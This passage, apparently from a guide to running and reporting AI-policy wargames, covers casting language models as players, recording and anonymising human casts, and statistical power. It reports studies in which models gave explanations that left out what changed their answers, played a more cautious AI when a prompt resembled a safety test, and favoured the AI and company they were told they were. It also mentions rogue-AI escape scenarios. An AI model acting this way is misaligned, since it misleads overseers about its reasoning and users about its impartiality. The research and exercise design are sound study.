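None of these studies shows a model playing a particular office as its holder would. The closest match to expert players came from models that are now out of date, and the 2026 crisis comparison used students. A model can fill a minor role, such as an allied government that has to answer one request, but its moves aren't evidence of what that government would do. If a central player is missing, it's better to seat a human proxy who can use the model as staff. A scholar playing the Chinese president can ask it for three ways to answer a blockade, choose one, and explain the choice in the debrief. A model's explanation of its own choice is less reliable. Chupilkin cites research in which models gave reasons that left out the cue that had changed their answer.

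An organiser who still wants a model in an expert's seat can run a simple test. The organiser asks officials to write down their first move before the discussion, puts the same question to the model 20 times, and checks whether its answers fall within the officials' range. Passing this test is evidence only about the model's opening move.

The case for using a model as a sparring partner is stronger, because the exercise is meant to benefit the person playing and the opponent only has to be useful. A trade official can practise refusing the same demand five times in an evening without taking up a colleague's time. The evidence that this works is still thin, consisting of favourable surveys like the CIA's and small trials such as *AgentBnB* (2025), a one-person cybersecurity tabletop exercise with model-driven characters. Neither shows that people made better decisions in a later exercise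 with human opponents. The most likely fault is an opponent that gives in too easily. To check for this, the organiser can make an unreasonable demand of the model before the session and, if it agrees, change its persona or use a different model.

Rehearsing an exercise before the human run is the least demanding use of language models as players, because the organiser is only looking for faults in the design. If the American president never finds out about the theft in ten simulated runs of the Corvane exercise, the script probably gives him no way to, and the organiser can add an intelligence report in turn two. The organiser can also test whether one sentence in a role brief decides the ending by comparing 20 simulated runs that include it with 20 that don't. The organiser should repeat the comparison with another company's model, in case the effect is specific to the first model.

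A rehearsal with models can't show that a brief is too long, since a model reads ten pages in seconds. It also won't reveal that two players dislike each other or that the discussion will overrun. The organiser needs a trial run with colleagues to find these problems.

### When a model plays an AI or its maker

Having an AI play the AI's role spares a human player the trouble of imagining one, but the other players may take its moves as showing what AI systems would do. The moves come from one company's product, which was trained to behave acceptably and is responding to a persona. Chupilkin's result suggests that a model may play a more cautious AI when the prompt sounds like a safety test, as most prompts about an AI escaping its makers' control probably do.

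Models from different developers also seem to have different strategic styles. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. Payne found striking parallels when newer models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Choosing a model is therefore part of casting. But a single run isn't enough to judge a model's style, because *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rerunning a crisis prompt changed the decisions.

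Language models may also favour the AI system they are told they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o favoured ChatGPT's name over Gemini's in 94% of its answers when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in under 1% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Models also favoured the company behind their assigned identity and, less consistently, its chief executive. The preference had small effects on ratings of job candidates and software. Instructions to be neutral hardly reduced it.

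These results come from 2025 models matching words, which is very different from running a company in a crisis. Still, an organiser shouldn't have a model play its own developer, or a rival, and then report which company behaved more responsibly. Using a fictional company doesn't remove the effect. When Lehr and colleagues told models that they were Kingo, a fictional AI, the models favoured Kingo's fictional maker. A model told that it is Corvane's AI may therefore side with Corvane for that reason alone. If the exercise is about the AI's loyalty, the organiser should decide that loyalty with a die roll, write the result into the persona, and have models from at least two developers play the role.

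## Recording who played and judging the results

Readers can weigh the result of an exercise only if the organiser reports who filled each seat, whether a deputy secretary, a student or a language model. Organisers can also record how they chose the players, even if they can't improve the selection. Few examine that choice closely. An interview study summarised on *Wargaming Research*, a scholar's website, found that professional game designers worry about how experts are selected and about the experts' biases during play. The designers dealt with the biases but were unable and unwilling to address the selection.

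### What to record about each cast

If 60 officials are invited and eight come, those eight probably care more about AI than the other 52. The organiser should therefore record how many people were invited, how many accepted and how many played in each run, because a total for the series can hide one very unusual cast.

Job titles alone don't describe players' backgrounds in enough detail. The International Crisis Wargame was about nuclear weapons, and 56% of its 580 players called themselves senior professionals, but only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. A reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate how qualified the players were. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed their players before and after the game about expertise, age, gender and education, and acknowledged that the sample leaned towards Americans.

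One sentence on how the organiser found the players can help readers judge the results. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an exercise on AI and animal welfare whose organisers picked people for their potential influence on the animal movement, then gave them roles that matched their expertise. That is a sensible way to choose players whose thinking the organisers hope to change, but it also means readers should not treat the moves made by players in the animal agriculture roles as a forecast.

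The organiser should ask players about earlier games they have played, including earlier runs of the same scenario, and count repeat players so that the summary doesn't report the number of seats filled as the number of people. The organiser should also record who paid the players, who paid for the event, whether either payer had a stake in the outcome, and how the players answered the questionnaire on beliefs about AI.

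For each role, the organiser records who played it, how that person got it, and whether they had held the job, worked with someone who had, or neither. Late changes are easy to forget. If a former White House aide cancels that morning and a junior analyst plays the president instead, the printed programme will be wrong. When a language model plays a role, the organiser records the model's name and version and the full prompt.

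### Publishing the cast without naming anyone

An organiser who has promised anonymity can still publish most of this, but not in its original form, because an entry such as "Serving deputy secretary, commerce" describes only one person. The simplest protection is to merge categories until each covers at least three people. Leaving a category blank doesn't work, because a reader who knows that 12 people played and can account for eight can work out that the blank covers four. Readers can also subtract across a series. If an organiser publishes totals for three runs and later for all four, readers can work out the figures for the fourth.

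The table shows both versions for an invented run of the Corvane exercise.

| Item | Private record | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 31 invited, 15 accepted, 12 played | The same |
| Backgrounds | Serving deputy secretary of commerce, former White House aide, retired trade negotiator, former intelligence officer; security manager at an AI lab, two founders of software companies; scholar of Chinese politics, AI safety researcher, three policy analysts | 4 current or former officials, 3 people from technology companies, 5 researchers and analysts |
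| How found | 2 nominated by agencies, 2 by companies; 5 known to the organiser, 3 suggested by other players | 4 nominated by employers, 8 through personal contacts |
| Earlier games | One player had played six AI futures exercises and three had played one; nobody had played this scenario | 4 had played an AI futures exercise before, none of them this scenario |
| Pay | No fees; travel paid for the trade negotiator and two analysts; a foundation funded the event | No fees; travel paid for 3; a foundation funded the event |
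| Year by which AI is as likely as not to do a lab researcher's whole job | 2028, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2035, 2045, never | Median 2030; 9 answered 2032 or earlier, 3 later or never |
| Familiarity with the role | Each player's name, role and experience of it | 3 had held a similar job, 5 had worked with someone who had, 4 had done neither |
| Late changes | 4 withdrew in the last week, including a former treasury official; a policy analyst took her role as treasury secretary with a day's notice | 4 withdrew in the last week; an analyst took over one cabinet role at a day's notice |

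The published version still shows that most players expected AI to advance quickly, that two-thirds came through personal contacts, and that an unprepared analyst sat in the cabinet. It doesn't link backgrounds to roles, because "A serving official played the commerce secretary", with a date and a city, might let a reporter identify her.

Anonymity is harder to protect from the other players, who know who was in the room. They could guess who answered "never", so the published version groups that answer with two others. Before publishing, the organiser can ask a colleague who wasn't involved to spend an hour with a search engine trying to identify any of the players from the table. The invitation should also include an example of what the organiser will publish about the players. An outside reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can compare the private record with the published one.

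### Testing whether the cast mattered

In the early 1950s, two divisions at RAND ran simulations of nuclear crises and got opposite results. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, and the social scientists held back. But as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) explains, the divisions had also built different games, and the social scientists' version was much more realistic and engaged the players' emotions. Because both the players and the games differed, nobody can tell from these results whether mathematicians are the more dangerous players. If each division had also played the other's game, the results would have shown whether the difference came from the players or the games.

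Exercises about AI have the same problem. Sentient Futures ran the AI Futures Project's exercise once without changes, again with a new scenario about animal welfare, and then with further modifications. Each change probably improved the game, but the three sessions can't show what difference the players made.

To test fairly whether officials and researchers would treat Corvane differently, an organiser would change only the cast.

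1. Before the first run, choose one outcome and define it, such as "the US government takes control of Corvane by the end of turn three". An organiser who compares 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the casts behave identically.
2. Fix the scenario, the role briefs, the drafted options and the dice results.
3. Use one facilitator, working from a script, and alternate the casts. If all the researchers play first, the officials get a more practised facilitator.
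4. Keep the number of players the same, and match the casts on age and earlier games as far as possible.
5. Draw lots for the roles among everyone who could plausibly play them.
6. Ask someone who doesn't know which cast played to read the transcript, without names and job titles, and decide whether the outcome occurred.

The International Crisis Wargame followed rules of this kind strictly, as Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) describe in *Wargaming as a Methodology*. Facilitators read from a script and could give no information beyond it. Players were assigned to teams at random, and teams chose from a fixed list of actions. Players picked their own roles, which did little harm because the roles carried no special powers or information. But in the Corvane exercise the president can nationalise the company, and the person who volunteers for that role may be the one who most wants to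 use that power.

An organiser can randomly assign players to tables, though not to careers. Suppose she recruits 24 people who expect AI to transform the world soon and 24 who don't. She draws lots to fill one table with 12 believers, one with 12 sceptics, and two with six of each. If believers at the mixed tables act differently from those at the all-believer table, the cause is either the mixture or chance, because the lots decided who sat where.

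Researchers usually find it easier to randomise the scenario than the players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in early 2023 in which every player had at least ten years of national security experience. Varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy, but this result can't show whether less experienced players would have reacted differently.

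### Why 576 places are hard to fill

Suppose the US government takes control of Corvane in 30% of runs with researchers and in 70% of runs with officials. That would be a huge difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs *n* runs with each cast:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.3)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The first square root measures how much the results would vary if both casts had the average rate of 50%, and the second how much they vary at the real rates. The formula gives (1.386 + 0.544)² ÷ 0.16, or 23.3, so the organiser needs 24 runs with each cast. At 12 players a run, the 48 runs have 576 places to fill.

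| Real rates in the two casts | Runs with each cast | Places, at 12 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 240 |
| 30% and 70% | 24 | 576 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 2,328 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for as few as ten runs. It also assumes that the runs are independent, so the organiser needs more runs if the same people play repeatedly or if players tell later players what happened.

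Half of the 576 places would be for officials. The programme would take two years at two runs a month, and a scenario written for the AI of 2026 would look dated by the end. The organiser also can't keep improving the exercise as she learns from it.

Tight control also has drawbacks. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism, and how engaged the players are. The International Crisis Wargame had no opponent or adjudication, so that its teams' results could be compared, and nothing a team did in the first scenario affected the second. That design allowed 115 games. Even with that many, a difference between groups of teams could be due to chance. In the first scenario, about 40% of the teams that could attack the rival's nuclear command system put their own forces on alert, compared with 28% of the teams that couldn't. If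 half the teams were in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

An organiser can answer narrower questions with smaller comparisons. With the same 30% and 70%, comparing players' written first moves would take only 24 people from each group instead of 24 runs. She can also reuse a decision from a finished run, for example by writing up what the president knew just before nationalising Corvane, giving the page to 48 other people, half of them officials, and asking each what they would do. This loses the pressure of the moment and the other players' arguments, but it takes only ten minutes.

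A single run can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. If a second cast of officials refuses to nationalise Corvane, that disproves the claim that officials always would.

Agreement between very different casts is also worth reporting, but readers can easily overrate it. If something happens in four runs out of four, its real rate could still be as low as 47%, because an event with that rate would happen in all four runs about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%.

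### A checklist for readers

Readers can ask the questions below about any published exercise. The last two columns show how a bad answer affects forecasts, which are claims about what real people would do, and lists of ideas or gaps, which contain options, worries and missing capabilities that came up during play.

| Question | Bad answer | Confidence in a forecast | Confidence in a list of ideas or gaps |
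|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a description of the cast for each run? | Only a total, or "experts" | Lower | About the same |
| Did the players resemble the people the claim is about? | No | Much lower | About the same for ideas, lower for gaps |
| Did the players disagree about AI beforehand? | No, or nobody asked | Lower | The same for what is on the list, but more may be missing |
| Had players seen the scenario before? | Several had | Lower | The same |
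| Did the organisers keep the scenario the same between runs? | No | Lower | The same |
| Did the script or rules push towards the result? | Yes | Much lower | Lower only for the items that the script raised |
| Is it clear in how many runs each result occurred? | No | Lower | The same |
| Did the people who designed the game also choose and interpret the findings? | Yes, with no outside check | Lower | Slightly lower, since they may have left things out |
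| Would the players know if the missing thing existed? | No | No effect | Lower for gaps |
| Did a player or funder stand to gain from the result? | Yes | Lower | Lower for recommendations |

Who played matters more for forecasts than for ideas, because readers have no other way to check a forecast. If a student suggests that a rogue AI might disable the phone network, a telecoms engineer can assess the suggestion without knowing who made it, and it doesn't matter that it came up only once. Gaps in an agency's plans fall between the two, because outsiders, like many of the players at the Johns Hopkins symposium, may not know what plans the agency has.

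### Applying it to two published reports

Intelligence Rising does better than most exercises on the first question, since its record lists where the games took place and roughly how many players worked on AI. It does badly on the others that matter for a forecast. Nobody asked players what they believed beforehand, the record doesn't show which cast produced which outcome, and the designers also ran the games and interpreted them. An independent party did conduct the session in which the three lead facilitators set out their conclusions. That may have kept one of them from dominating, but it couldn't add anything that all three had forgotten or never noticed.

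The cast can support claims about people like its members, who were mostly young, Western and already interested in AI. Such players, under these rules, found it hard to keep agreements to slow down, and many of them pictured AI companies as less careful than governments. The cast doesn't support claims about how Chinese leaders or the heads of AI companies would behave. The storylines are a good source of hypotheses, and the facilitators' advice that governments should bring in outside experts early can be judged on its merits. The cast is the right one for testing whether the game teaches its players something, but a comparison of their answers before and after playing is missing.

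Smith and colleagues describe the cast of each Robot Insurgency run and disclose in a footnote that they adjusted the scenario between runs. They also claim less, mostly listing issues, capabilities and plans, and they usually say whether a point came up in all four runs, in two, or in one. For example, players in two runs worried about how the public would react and disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy robots that might be infected. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have got into the telecommunications network, so the government might have no safe way to coordinate its response. Although it came up only once, that point is among the most useful in the report.

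But the report doesn't identify the run, so readers can't tell whether the point came from the group of officials or a group of analysts. Adding run numbers to the findings would have let readers match each finding to its cast in the table.

Readers should treat the gaps with more caution. Because so many of the players were analysts, the agencies concerned should check the players' doubts about shutting down infected machines. RAND's note-takers recorded needs that the discussion implied as well as those that players stated, and RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then picked out the key issues. Some items on the list may therefore be the analysts' inferences, and labelling each one "stated" or "inferred" would show readers which.

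All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI. This is a good reason to consider setting one up now, since it would take few resources and several kinds of players saw a use for it. But because so few of the players were principals, it is weak evidence that a real Principals Committee would turn to China in such a crisis.

RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether that helps. If officials play the new version and analysts mostly played the old one, any improvement could be due to either the new version or the different players. RAND could avoid this by dividing the next groups it recruits between the two versions at random.
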